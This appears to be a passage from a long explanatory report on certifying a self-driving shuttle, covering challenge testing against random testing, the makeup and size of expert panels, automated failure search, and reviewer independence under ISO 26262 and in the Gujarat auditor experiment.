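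What a challenge test shows depends on what the challenger knows. Weng and colleagues prove that if a tester knows nothing about a system, and every possible behaviour is equally likely, no order of testing is better than any other on average, because an order that finds faults quickly in one possible system finds them slowly in another. For example, one of the two controllers for their two-legged robot was especially vulnerable to pushes from the rear left, so a tester who began with those pushes would have found its failures sooner than the other controller's.

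Weng and colleagues acknowledge that real vehicles are never quite so mysterious, since they obey physics, have limited brakes, and were built to follow traffic rules. The theorem still shows that a challenger's advantage comes from knowledge of the system. An expert with access to the shuttle's training data and design has grounds for suspicion that an equally clever outsider lacks.

### What a clean record leaves open

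If the shuttle passes all 200 of the panel's challenge tests, the panel still cannot say how often it will fail on the route. The shuttle might fail once in ten million trips, or once in a thousand trips in a way that nobody on the panel thought of, and it could have passed the same 200 tests either way. After 200 random trips without a failure, the panel could at least say with 95% confidence that the shuttle fails on fewer than 1.5% of trips, though that is a poor guarantee for a passenger vehicle.

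Frankl and colleagues make the general objection that if testers select tests in any way other than by frequency of use, the chance of a failure under test has no necessary relation to the chance of a failure in use. This applies to bad results too, so a shuttle that fails 60 of 200 challenge tests does not necessarily fail on 30% of its trips.

The problem is worst for the most reliable systems. Random tests of such a system almost never fail, so looking for defects is the only way to improve it. But Frankl and colleagues note that even a successful search cannot demonstrate the reliability it has achieved. That would take an infeasible amount of operational testing, which is the obstacle Kalra and Paddock met when they calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability.

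A clean record is evidence against a serious fault if the panel is good at finding faults. Suppose the panel initially puts the probability that the shuttle has a serious fault at 50%. If it would find such a fault nine times out of ten, a clean record reduces that probability to 9%. If it would find one only three times out of ten, the same record reduces it only to 41%. The value of the record therefore depends on the panel's detection rate, which nobody knows unless someone has measured it on systems with known faults.

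### Random tests as the core

In 2023, Nessler and colleagues made random tests the core of assessment, and they explain why with the example of a knife. Its makers trained it on apples, broccoli and melons. It works on most vegetables, but it cannot cut one variety of apple and fails most of the time outside the kitchen. A buyer needs to know the probability that the knife will fail while someone prepares a meal in a private household in Europe, and only tests on a random sample of such meals can show that probability.

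They require three things, which for the shuttle would look roughly like this:

- **A distribution.** Someone describes how to draw one trip at random, including the date, hour, weather and traffic. The description must be clear enough for independent engineers who know the field to understand it in the same way.
- **A minimum performance.** A risk analysis of the shuttle's task sets the limit, for example one failure to yield to a pedestrian in a million trips.
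- **A valid test.** The testers draw independent samples after the training has ended. No information about them may reach the training beforehand, whether through the data or through what the engineers happen to know.

Nessler and Doms co-wrote both this 2023 paper and the driving proposal of the year before, and on procedure the later paper mostly completes the earlier one. The proposal already used random scenarios at the first gate and again in the field test, and it left the performance target to lawmakers. The 2023 paper explains what would make those random tests valid and allows "other quantitative and qualitative tests" beside them, which can include challenge tests.

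The two papers differ on when testing can stop. The 2022 paper continues testing until the experts are convinced, but under the 2023 paper's standard their conviction cannot make up for a missing measurement. If a panel has found no fault but there are too few random tests to support the required failure rate, the 2022 paper's closing clause would let the panel stop, and the 2023 paper would not. The papers also differ on simulation. The first gate relies on virtual driving for its statistics, whereas the 2023 paper says that valid testing relies on real-world data and allows synthetic samples only in part, with a mathematical justification for each application. For a shuttle that should fail less than once in a million trips, relying on real-world samples brings back the problem of mileage.

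Random testing also needs expert judgement, because somebody has to choose the distribution that the test trips are drawn from. Frankl and colleagues remark that even a crude profile of how people will use a program takes considerable effort. If the shuttle's testers build theirs from recordings made between March and June, it will contain no harvest traffic, and even a million random trips won't test how the shuttle handles trailers that shed straw on the road in August. A challenger who knows the village can point out this gap in the test, which may be more useful than any suspicion the panel has about the shuttle itself.

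### A catalogue and a weighted random test at Mcity

Random tests become more efficient with importance sampling, in which testers draw dangerous situations more often than they occur in real traffic and then correct for the difference. Suppose real drivers force their way into a roundabout once in 10,000 encounters, and the simulator makes them do it once in ten. Each resulting crash then counts as one-thousandth of a crash. Nessler and colleagues allow this method in their 2023 paper if the testers adapt the performance measures to it.

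Liu and colleagues used it at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, to examine an open-source driving system called Autoware.Universe. The operating domain was city streets with a 30 mph limit, in daylight and sunny or cloudy weather. The main results come from a simulated copy of the facility's roads. They bypassed the perception software and gave the system the true positions of everything around it, so the results show how it planned and drove but don't show whether it would have detected a pedestrian.

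One half of the trial, the Driver Licensing Test, was a catalogue of 14 scenarios, which between them represent 71.5% of crashes in that kind of domain. Liu and colleagues divided the scenarios into 723 cases at different levels of risk and ran each case three times. One collision in three runs failed the case, and one failed case failed the scenario. Autoware avoided a collision in 499 cases, or 69%, but passed only 6 of the 14 scenarios. These are some of the results:

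| Scenario | Cases passed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 50 of 50 | Pass |
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 7 of 33 | Fail |
| Autoware merges into a roundabout | 40 of 40 | Pass |
| Another vehicle merges into the roundabout | 19 of 74 | Fail |
| Oncoming vehicle drifts into the lane | 0 of 51 | Fail |

The two pedestrian scenarios show how much a catalogue can reveal about a fault. Autoware passed every case at the crosswalk but failed cases in which the pedestrian crossed elsewhere. In one of these, the pedestrian was 14.7 metres away at the start, which Liu and colleagues classed as low risk, but Autoware braked late and weakly and hit the pedestrian. Its designers could therefore start by looking at how it treats people who cross away from a crosswalk.

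The other half, the Driving Intelligence Test, measured how often Autoware crashed. The system drove about 3,500 laps among simulated cars, and an algorithm made the most threatening car at each moment more likely to do something dangerous. After correction for the added danger, the rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 332 miles. The human rate in Michigan is 3.00 × 10⁻⁶, about a thousand times lower. The 14 scenarios could not have supplied that comparison, because they contain far more danger than real traffic and their results are not corrected for it.

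The accuracy of the crash rate depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. Liu and colleagues report that their simulated human drivers crash at 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, very close to the real figure. But the agreement is partly a result of their adjusting the drivers' rate of inattention to fit the crash records. They also excluded laps on which Autoware got stuck. These problems could not plausibly explain a thousandfold difference from the human rate, but they would matter for a system close to that rate.

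The statistical half also found faults that nobody had been looking for. In a small roundabout, Autoware froze when another car encroached slightly from one particular position. Liu and colleagues reported the problem, and the developers fixed it. This favours random testing, but Autoware crashed so often that almost any method would have found something. Such accidental discoveries are rare with a system that fails once in a million trips, although weighting makes them less rare.

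Liu and colleagues treated Autoware as a black box and used no knowledge of its design. Their trial included a catalogue and a weighted random test but no challenger, so it did not test the Austrian idea. A fairer comparison would give a panel of challengers the same 936 hours of computing and full access to the code, then compare the faults each side found.

Liu and colleagues also demonstrated the method on the real track. A Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 passed all ten cases they tried, five with a dummy vehicle and five with a dummy child. Unlike Autoware, the Tesla had to rely on its own sensors. The demonstration shows that an outsider can run such tests on a commercial car without the maker's help, but ten passes in two scenarios are very little evidence of how safe the car is.

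### When one pass stands for many

Li and colleagues object that mileage figures don't measure how much of real-life driving the test conditions covered, and that a car can travel a long way without meeting a conflict. They also criticise most searches for dangerous scenarios for not checking whether a safe response exists. They judge a test by whether it forces the system to react, whether a safe reaction was possible, and whether its result lets a tester predict others.

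The last requirement, and the hardest to meet, is that a system be determinate as well as rational. Li and colleagues call a system determinate if it continues a manoeuvre in the same way when the test starts partway through. Seven of the eight systems failed this requirement for simple braking, and all eight failed it for acceleration. Apollo, another open-source system, needed 26 metres more to stop when the test began at 27.5 m/s than when it began at 30 m/s and the vehicle slowed through 27.5 on the way. A tester who had seen only the run from 30 m/s would have badly underestimated the stopping distance from the lower speed.

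Li and colleagues conclude that no current test method can give strong enough guarantees for such systems, and that makers should design them to be rational and determinate from the start. They tested open systems, which are not the best on the road, in simulated encounters between a few vehicles, so their results don't show that commercial systems behave as erratically. The results do suggest that design matters, because all four systems that used a single trained network from sensors to driving were irrational, while Apollo was the only irrational one among the four built from separate modules.

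Their 2024 paper concludes that makers should use trained components only for perception and traditional methods for decisions. A panel could ask the village shuttle's maker to do this. If the shuttle brakes at a fixed deceleration, a few tests can represent a whole range of speeds. No such rule predicts whether its camera system will detect a person in a white coat against snow, so the panel would still have to think of testing that case.

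## Who the challengers are: knowledge, numbers and machine help

The panel's makeup affects whether anyone on it thinks of the white coat. Nessler and colleagues call the trustworthiness of a driving system an interdisciplinary challenge, but the only challengers they name are AI scientists. They would find some of the village shuttle's faults sooner than anyone else, but would probably overlook others.

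### What different experts would find in the shuttle

A machine-learning researcher examines how the maker trained the system. TÜV Austria's auditors have done this with several AI systems in use, and *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) lists the mistakes they commonly found. Test data had leaked into the training, the maker had defined the domain of use poorly, or nobody was monitoring for bias or for gradual changes in the incoming data. Any of these could hide a fault in the shuttle. If the maker's description of the route never mentions winter, the researcher will ask about snow, but may not think to ask what happens when a stone cracks the camera housing.

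Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024), in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, describe how safety engineers usually work under standards such as ISO 26262 for cars. The engineers identify the situations that could injure someone, assess the risk and limit how often the components involved may fail. But one of the 15 experts interviewed for the paper pointed out that safety engineering also relies on two assumptions that trained networks violate. The first assumption is that a single test value can stand for a whole group of similar values. An engineer who assumes this will test a self-driving shuttle with one pedestrian in one coat and conclude that it can handle pedestrians in other coats. The second is that a competent programmer wrote the software, so its errors will not look random.

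A driving examiner would notice if the shuttle hesitated at every junction or passed cyclists too closely. Examiners can judge a learner after a short drive because they know how people behave. Someone who gives way to a man in grey will also give way to a woman in red. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) makes the same point about pilots and nuclear operators, who qualify through tests, education and supervised hours. These procedures rely on the candidate being human, so they don't transfer easily to AI. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes how researchers adapted the assessment for trainee controllers at NATS, the British air traffic control company, so that machines could take it in a simulated copy of UK airspace. The adapted version covers only the fundamentals of the job. An examiner on the shuttle's panel could judge from experience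 whether its driving was acceptable, but others would have to work out which other situations each pass covers.

A human-factors specialist studies how people and machines affect each other, a subject the proposal mostly leaves to general regulation. Passengers can do little except press an emergency button and wait, so the specialist would ask whether a frightened twelve-year-old can find the button. The specialist would also ask whether the village children will learn that the shuttle always stops and start stepping out to make it brake. If they do, recordings made before the shuttle arrived will not include this behavior.

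People who know the road would add scenes that outsiders haven't heard of. A farmer might know that meltwater freezes across one bend in February, and that people walk decorated cattle down from the mountain pastures along the shuttle's route in September. But local people judge difficulty by what is hard for a human driver. They may warn the panel about a hairpin bend that gives the shuttle no trouble, but not mention a life-size poster of a cyclist at the bus stop, which the shuttle might mistake for a real one.

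The cattle example shows why these people should work together, since none of them would have built the whole test alone. The farmer suggests the scene, and the machine-learning researcher checks whether the training pictures include cows with flowers and bells on their heads. The safety engineer asks what the shuttle does with an object it cannot classify, and the examiner decides how a good driver would behave.

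Some evidence for this comes from software. *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) includes a trial in which three groups looked for problems in the same voice-operated banking system. On average, one person without special training found 22% of the known problems, a usability specialist found 41%, and a specialist who also knew that kind of interface found 60%. The best challenger for the shuttle may therefore be someone who knows both machine learning and driving. Such people are scarce, so a panel will usually need experts from each field to design tests together.

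### What a challenger can see

Suppose the shuttle fails to slow down at dusk for a woman pushing a bicycle. What the panel can find out next depends on how much the maker lets it see. Each row below adds to the access in the row above.

| What the panel can see | What it can find out | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | Which changes of coat, speed or light make the shuttle brake | Which part of the system failed |
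| Logs | Whether perception detected the woman, when, and as what | Why it missed her |
| Training data and records | How many people with bicycles the training pictures contain, and in what light | Whether a shortage of them caused the failure |
| Code and trained model | Every calculation, and which parts of the code no test has run | What the numbers inside a trained network mean |

TÜV Austria's 2021 catalogue makes full access a condition of certification. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) show how such access can help testers find faults. They read the planning code of Apollo, one of the open-source systems that Li and colleagues tested, and listed 80 ways it can switch between situations, for example from following a lane to stopping at a stop sign. They built tests for 30 of these. In 20,635 tests, they recorded 520 hazardous outcomes, in which the vehicle crashed,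 got stuck or failed to complete its mission. They traced these to 15 causes, 14 of them previously unknown.

In one case, the vehicle never moved into the lane it needed to reach its destination. Apollo's code allowed a lane change only if the centres of the two lanes were less than 3.8 metres apart, and here they were 3.88 metres apart. An observer in the street could have taken the failure to change lanes for excessive caution. In another case, the vehicle had stopped with its nose just past the line at a stop sign when it recalculated its route, and it then treated the place as ordinary road. Apollo stops at signs by placing an imaginary wall in front of the vehicle. Only the stop-sign code could remove the wall, so the vehicle stayed there permanently. Kim and colleagues repaired both faults and two others, and the failures disappeared.

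Testers with access to the code can also see which parts of the system the tests have missed. Kim and colleagues' tests exercised 63% of the decision points they measured. One stage, in which the vehicle creeps forward before a right turn at traffic lights, never ran because the vehicle was always moving too fast to trigger it. A tester who could see only the vehicle's behaviour would have watched many successful right turns without knowing that part of the turning code was untested.

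People wrote Apollo's planning code and can read it, but a trained network has no line of code that sets a value such as 3.8 metres. To examine a network, a panel would need explainable AI, such as a heat map of the pixels that most influenced a decision. Fresz and colleagues interviewed people in early 2024 who all knew something about both explainable AI and certification. The interviewees said these tools had helped them find errors and bias, check whether a model was plausible and understand their data, but they did not expect the tools to provide assurance that a system is safe. Different methods can explain the same decision differently, and nobody can tell which explanation is true. Some methods also give a different explanation when someone repeats the analysis.

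For the shuttle, heat maps are safer to use for finding errors than for giving assurance. Suppose a heat map suggests that the system recognised a pedestrian mainly by her bright bag. The panel can stage the scene again without the bag. The result is sound even if the heat map was misleading, because the shuttle's behaviour on the track doesn't depend on the heat map. If the maker instead submits heat maps as proof that the shuttle recognises human bodies, there is no such check. Two of the interviewees warned that certifiers today check whether a maker's evidence meets the standard but assume that the evidence is correct. An explanation of a network can be wrong even when the maker is honest, so at least one challenger needs the skill to reproduce it independently.

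The interviewees disagreed about how much explainable AI should count in certification. Some expected it to have little influence, while others wanted it as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification, with human inspectors still involved. Fresz and colleagues recruited the interviewees through their own contacts in the German-speaking countries, and the tools have developed since, so the interviews are best read as informed opinion from 2024.

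### How many challengers a panel needs

Even a well-chosen expert misses things, which is a reason to have several. Let p be the chance that one challenger finds a given fault during their whole examination. The challenger misses it with a chance of 1 − p, and if n challengers work independently, they all miss it with a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ. The share of faults that the panel can expect to find is therefore:

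1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Nielsen and Landauer fitted this formula to 11 studies of software, five in which they counted the problems users ran into and six in which evaluators inspected the interface. The value of p averaged 0.31 but ranged from 0.12 to 0.58. The table gives the share of faults found for three values of p.

| Challengers | p = 0.1 | p = 0.31 | p = 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 31% | 58% |
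| 2 | 19% | 52% | 82% |
| 5 | 41% | 84% | 99% |
| 10 | 65% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The popular rule that five evaluators are enough comes from the middle column. If p is 0.1, five people find only 41% of the faults, and the panel needs 18 people to find the share that five found in the average software study. For a driving system, p could easily be low. Nielsen and Landauer expected problems to be easier to find in a rough first design than in a polished one, and a shuttle's maker has already tested it for years before a panel sees it.

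The right number also depends on how much harm a fault could do. Nielsen and Landauer estimated that up to 16 evaluators would be worth their fees on a medium-large software project. They based the estimate on how much money they expected a company to save by fixing a confusing screen. A fault that could kill a child would justify a much larger panel.

The formula treats all faults as equally visible, which is a serious weakness here. If the shuttle had 100 faults, with p at 0.6 for 50 of them and 0.02 for the other 50, the average would again be 0.31. Five challengers would find nearly all the obvious faults but only about five of the hidden ones, for a total of 54, where the formula predicts 84. Fifteen challengers would find 63, where the formula predicts more than 99. Nielsen and Landauer's own data include a similar case, in which 15 people tried out a set of office programs and ran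 into 145 problems, 76 of which affected only one person.

The formula also assumes that the challengers are independent. Suppose that all five are machine-learning researchers with similar training, and that none of them would think of half of the shuttle's faults. Each finds 62% of the other half, so p is still 0.31. Together the five find just under 50% of all the faults, and adding a hundred similar researchers could not raise that above half. Adding one examiner or farmer would help such a panel more than adding any number of researchers.

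Experts who examine the same thing tend to report different problems. Usability researchers call this the evaluator effect. In a 2001 review of 11 studies, Morten Hertzum and Niels Ebbe Jacobsen divided the number of problems that both evaluators in a pair found by the number that at least one of them found. This overlap, averaged over all pairs in each study, ranged from 5% to 65%.

Even careful evaluators can have a small overlap. Under the formula, two equally good and independent evaluators should have an overlap of p / (2 − p), which is only 18% when p is 0.31. A small overlap does mean that a single expert's list is a poor guide to which faults exist. Challengers of a driving system might agree more often, because a crash is easier to recognise than a confusing menu, or less often, because they choose their own tests from a far larger range of possibilities. The overlap also depends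 on which findings count as the same fault. Kim and colleagues, for example, first sorted their 520 hazardous outcomes into 156 groups and later into 15 causes.

A panel can estimate p from the overlap between its members' findings. If two challengers find 10 faults each on average and 16 different ones between them, then p is 2 − 16/10, or 0.4. The estimated total is 10 / 0.4, or 25 faults, which leaves nine undiscovered. In Nielsen and Landauer's data, the standard deviation of such estimates was 21% with four evaluators and 9% with six. As with the formula, the estimate would be too low if many faults were nearly invisible. The method also works only if the challengers first examine the shuttle separately and keep their own lists. If they begin with a group discussion, nobody can tell which faults each would have found alone.

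### How a program searches for failures

A program can try far more scenarios than a person can. A well-known method, adaptive stress testing, looks for the most probable way in which a system can fail. Engineers had applied it to aircraft collision avoidance before they applied it to cars. For the shuttle, it would work like this:

1. The testers put the shuttle's software in a simulator and define a failure, for example a collision within 30 seconds.
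2. They decide what the search program may control, such as a cyclist's steering, a tractor's speed or the noise in a sensor.
3. At each moment the program chooses an action for each of these. The simulator advances one step and reports whether a failure has occurred.
4. The program scores the run. It subtracts points for every improbable action and a large penalty if the run ends without a failure.
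5. It uses the scores to choose its next run, returning more often to the beginnings that led to good scores, and repeats this many times.

Penalising improbable actions keeps the search away from absurd accidents. The penalty grows with the negative logarithm of an action's probability, so adding penalties is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Suppose the shuttle crashes if a cyclist swerves (a chance of 1 in 100) and a tractor then brakes (1 in 10). The two penalties add up to 6.9. Another crash requires three events with a chance of 1 in 20 each, and its penalties add up to 9.0. The program ranks the first crash higher because it is eight times as probable. The program works without access to the driving system's internals, so a panel with access only to the system's behaviour could use it.

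The testers do need to know the probabilities. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, point out that this may be impossible when the surrounding vehicles choose between whole manoeuvres and react to one another. They replaced the probabilities with human judgement by having people label single moments from simulated drives as dangerous or not. A neural network learned to predict the labels, and its predictions became part of the score, so the labels guided the whole search and not just its starting points.

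The score for each moment was (1 − σ²)βμ + σ²h, where μ is the average danger that the network predicts over repeated predictions and σ² is the variance of those predictions. h is a simple measure based on the distance to the car ahead, and β is a constant that puts μ and h on the same scale. A large σ² means that the network's prediction is uncertain, so the score depends more on h. This keeps unreliable predictions from steering the search in situations unlike any that people had labelled.

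Du and Driggs-Campbell tested a trained driving program on a simulated three-lane motorway with 40 vehicles. Their search for failures controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the tested car. Each could change lane to the left or right, accelerate, brake or carry on, which gives 390,625 combinations at every step. They measured how much of each failed run was unsafe under a published set of rules for safe driving. In one of two starting situations, the median unsafe share was 21% when the search used only distance and 32% when its score included human labels. The unsafe share was also higher with human labels in the other situation.

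They also tried using the tested program's own estimate of when its choice of action mattered most, but this helped only slightly. A car boxed in at a safe distance has one good option, to carry on, so the program rates the moment as critical although nothing is wrong. Just before an unavoidable crash, every option is equally bad, so the program rates the moment as unimportant. People watching from outside made neither mistake, which suggests that a challenger shouldn't rely on the system's own estimate of when it is in danger.

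In the experiment, human judgement led the search to failures that involved more dangerous driving. An engineer can learn more from these than from a crash that happens without warning. The results don't show that human judgement helped the search find more faults or find them sooner. Du and Driggs-Campbell also don't say who did the labelling, so it is unclear whether experts would do better than ordinary drivers.

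### Machine challengers since 2023

In 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues described a method called dense reinforcement learning in *Nature*. A program that learns by trial and reward makes slow progress in ordinary traffic because almost nothing dangerous happens. The researchers removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones, so that the simulated cars could learn when a dangerous manoeuvre would reveal the most. Tests with these cars ran 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than tests in normal traffic. The researchers corrected for the added danger so that they could still estimate the crash rate, as in the later trial at Mcity. Most machine challengers don't make this correction, so their results can't provide a crash rate.

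Other researchers gave the search more information about the system. In *Generating Critical Scenarios for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2024) gave their program the errors in the driving system's estimates of its own position and of nearby objects, measured against the true values in the simulator. If the system's estimate of where a pedestrian is is already wrong, the program can learn to add rain at that moment. The program produced 30% to 115% more collisions than an earlier method with less access to the system's state. But Nguyen and colleagues also widened the range of things the program could change, so better access may explain only part of the gain.

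Programs can now adapt to the tested vehicle during a drive with real cars. *VP-AutoTest* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test site where real and simulated vehicles share the same traffic. If the tested vehicle copes well, the program makes the vehicles around it more aggressive. In one test, as the vehicle turned left across the path of an oncoming car, the program sped that car up from 9 to 12 km/h to claim the right of way, and the tested vehicle did not slow down to yield. Across all the tests, the share of hazardous moments, with less than 2.5 seconds to a collision, rose from 2.64% to 5.80%. This makes testing more efficient, but the share doesn't show how often the tested vehicle was at fault, because the aggressive vehicles may be entirely to blame for some of those moments.

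Language models make it possible to start from a description in ordinary words. *Exploring Critical Testing Scenarios for Decision-Making Policies* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose a scenario and then, given the tested system's performance, a harder one. Xu and colleagues found that the models of the time were poor at fine adjustments and tended to suggest 50 where the revealing value was 51.7. At the shuttle's junction, where the decisive range lay between 22 and 28 metres, a model that tried 20, 25 and 30 metres would test that range only once. Xu and colleagues therefore used the language model to make large changes, then searched around promising scenarios with small random changes.

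Several projects in 2026 divide the work in a similar way. In *AnchorDrive* (2026), a language model lays out the scene, and a second model, better at realistic motion, redraws the vehicles' paths around the key points. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses a language model to turn a description into a formal specification that states which vehicle attacks and which responds. Conventional software then checks the specification and builds the scenario. Separate judging programs found 203 of the 204 accepted scenarios valid. Without the rule that fixes the order of attack and response, 41% of the scenarios with a car cutting in became collisions with a vehicle that had not reacted. So the rule prevents many of the unfair tests that earlier search programs produced. But the method produced valid scenarios for only 11 of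 the 16 types of crash it attempted, so a panel that relied on it alone would have no tests for the other five.

Makers use the same tools to improve their systems. *TrafficAlign* (2026) trains a language model on scenarios taken from real driving videos. The model's scenarios caused collision rates up to 10.8% higher than those of an earlier method, and further training on them cut the tested systems' average collision rate by up to 36.1%. But if the shuttle's maker has trained on one generator's scenarios, passing more scenarios from that generator is weak evidence that the shuttle can handle other situations. A panel should therefore ask which generators the maker used and choose a different one.

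For the same reason, a program that runs 20,000 tests doesn't replace even five challengers. Its tests all share the limits of its design. When Kim and colleagues ran a purely random search for nine hours, it found four faults, all in the first three hours, while their full method found ten. The extra hours didn't make up for the tests that the random search was unlikely to try.

### What people still decide

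People choose what a program looks for. Kim and colleagues included only one other vehicle in each test, travelling in the same direction as the tested one. None of their 15 causes concerns a pedestrian, and more computing would not have produced one. If the shuttle's panel used this program unchanged, the panel would learn a good deal about lane changes but nothing about children outside the school.

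The challengers also decide what counts as a failure. One of Kim and colleagues' criteria was standing still for longer than a set time. On the shuttle's route, stopping for a minute could be a fault at an empty junction but correct behind a herd of cattle. Cui and colleagues let testers and regulators choose the measure for each situation, but suggest the time left before a collision when one car follows another, and the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and the next reaching it at a junction. If the shuttle clears the crossing point one second before a car arrives, somebody has to decide whether one second is enough, and that depends on how much risk the village should accept.

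Programs will probably take over more of the work around these decisions. Kim and colleagues sorted failures by cause manually, but current language models could probably do much of this. Several experts whom Fresz and colleagues interviewed expected AI systems that examine other AI systems to matter more for certification than explainable AI. But a program that grades near misses still applies a limit, which the people who sign off must be able to defend.

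Realism is harder to judge, for people as well as programs. *SafeGen* (2026) generates videos of dangerous situations and had 30 licensed drivers rate their realism and threat. The drivers rated these videos higher than an earlier method's scenes. Drivers are good judges of whether a pedestrian moves the way people do, but no human would notice any faint traces of a video's artificial origin that would affect a network. To check for those, the panel needs its machine-learning researcher and a comparison with real recordings.

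When a safety driver takes over, Cui and colleagues' platform can continue the scene in simulation to find out whether the driving system would have coped. In one test, the safety driver slowed down to let an oncoming car pass before turning left. In the simulation, the driving system turned first and the oncoming car slowed down for it, so the researchers concluded that the system could have managed alone. That is true if a real driver would also have slowed down. A challenger who knows how people drive on that road should check this before counting the takeover as unnecessary.

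## Independence: who chooses, pays and can overrule the challengers

When a challenger decides that a safety driver took over unnecessarily, the maker's record improves. The decision may be correct, but residents have less reason to trust it if the maker funds the challenger's laboratory or can replace the challenger with someone more lenient. Nessler and colleagues don't specify who selects and pays the experts, so an authority that adopted their procedure would have to decide what kind of independence to require.

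### Four meanings of independence

People who call a reviewer independent may mean any of these things:

- The reviewer had no part in the design.
- The reviewer takes no money from the maker.
- The reviewer and the designers have no superior in common, so nobody with a stake in the product can replace or overrule the reviewer.
- The reviewer does not share the designers' assumptions.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) discusses how to check software written by AI agents. It starts from IEEE 1012, an engineering standard that distinguishes technical, financial and managerial independence, which roughly match the first three meanings. An organisation chart can't guarantee the fourth. The paper cites an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who found that programs written by separate people still failed in correlated ways.

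A challenger can easily become involved in the design by suggesting a repair. Suppose a challenger finds that the village shuttle brakes late for people in grey coats and suggests a lower detection threshold. If the maker adopts the suggestion, the challenger will next be testing their own idea. Sion and April would let a checker demonstrate a defect but never repair it. A panel could follow the same rule, or at least have a different member test the repair.

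A professor whose laboratory receives €300,000 a year from the shuttle's maker for battery research has a conflict of interest, even if she has never worked on the shuttle and is employed by the university, because her doctoral students' salaries depend on the maker renewing the grant. Disclosing the grant would warn the public but wouldn't change her incentive. If she reported that the shuttle failed to detect a child, her finding would still be credible, because anyone could repeat the test and she had a reason to keep quiet. But the village would have to take her word for it if she said she had searched hard and found no failures. A panel short of experts could therefore let her design challenge tests but exclude her from the sign-off.

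A panel can also depend on the maker even if the maker doesn't pay it. Suppose a public fund pays the members, but the contract lets the maker ask for a new panel if cooperation breaks down. If each panel has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a flawed shuttle, a maker that can try three panels has a 49% chance of getting it passed (1 − 0.8³). A ministry that has already announced the opening date could put similar pressure on a panel it appoints.

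In the last hard case, five professors from one department have no ties to the maker and nobody is influencing them, but they all believe that the maker's simulator renders wet roads well enough. Because they share this belief, they will all miss the same fault.

| Reviewer | No part in the design | No money from the maker | No shared superior | No shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor whose laboratory the maker funds | Yes | No | Yes | Unknown |
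| Publicly paid panel that the maker may replace | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Five publicly paid professors from one department | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Maker's employee from another department | Yes | No | Only up to a point | Doubtful |

Sion and April tested two ways of separating an AI checker from the AI that built the software, using three small services with 46 deliberately planted faults. A checker that started without the builder's conversation found more of the faults than the builder's own tests did. Using a model from a different company brought no further gain. Three small services are too few to show whether the same holds for driving systems, let alone for human checkers.

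A machine challenger also has an owner. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) sets out classes of independence for AI checkers and warns that a second AI does not become organisationally independent just by using a different prompt or model. If the shuttle's maker runs the challenger and can change its pass criteria, the maker is still assessing its own system.

### The levels in ISO 26262

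The car industry already grades independence. ISO 26262, its standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, rates hazards from A to D, with D the most demanding. In the standard's second part, ISO (2018) defines how far a reviewer must stand from the work under review:

| Level | Is the review required? | Who may carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | Recommended | Someone other than the person who did the work |
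| I1 | Required | Someone other than the person who did the work |
| I2 | Required | Someone outside the team, who does not report to the same direct superior |
| I3 | Required | Someone independent of the responsible department in management, resources and release authority |

Release authority is the power to decide that a product may go into production. If reviewers did not have to be independent of whoever holds it, a manager who wants to launch a self-driving shuttle in spring could also control the person reviewing the shuttle.

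The required level of independence depends on the type of review as well as the hazard's rating. If a braking failure in the shuttle rates D, the overall safety assessment and the review of the safety case both need I3. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. I2 is enough for the review of the test strategy, the part closest to a challenger's work. At a B rating, the overall assessment is only recommended. The review of the hazard analysis needs I3 whatever the rating. This makes sense because the ratings come from that analysis, so an engineer who underrates a hazard there weakens every later check.

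An I3 reviewer can still work for the maker. ISO describes this independence as organisational and defines it as separation from a department, so the reviewer and that department may answer to the same chief executive. The levels don't address shared assumptions. Two engineers in different departments may have learned from the same textbook and may trust the same simulator. *Design Assurance Evaluation of Microcontrollers for safety critical Avionics* (2018) compares ISO 26262 with DO-254, an aviation standard for electronic hardware, and points out that ISO 26262 calls for independence only in these confirming reviews, not in ordinary verification.

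ISO requires that reviewers have access to the relevant information and tools, and that the people who did the safety work support them. Outside professors often lack this access and support.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best controlled evidence on choosing and paying reviewers comes from factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those who filed false reports, and no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and the average fee of 24,000 rupees was less than it usually cost to take and analyse the samples.

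Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for two years. They took 473 plants, left 240 under the old rules and randomly selected 233 for a package of changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
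- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

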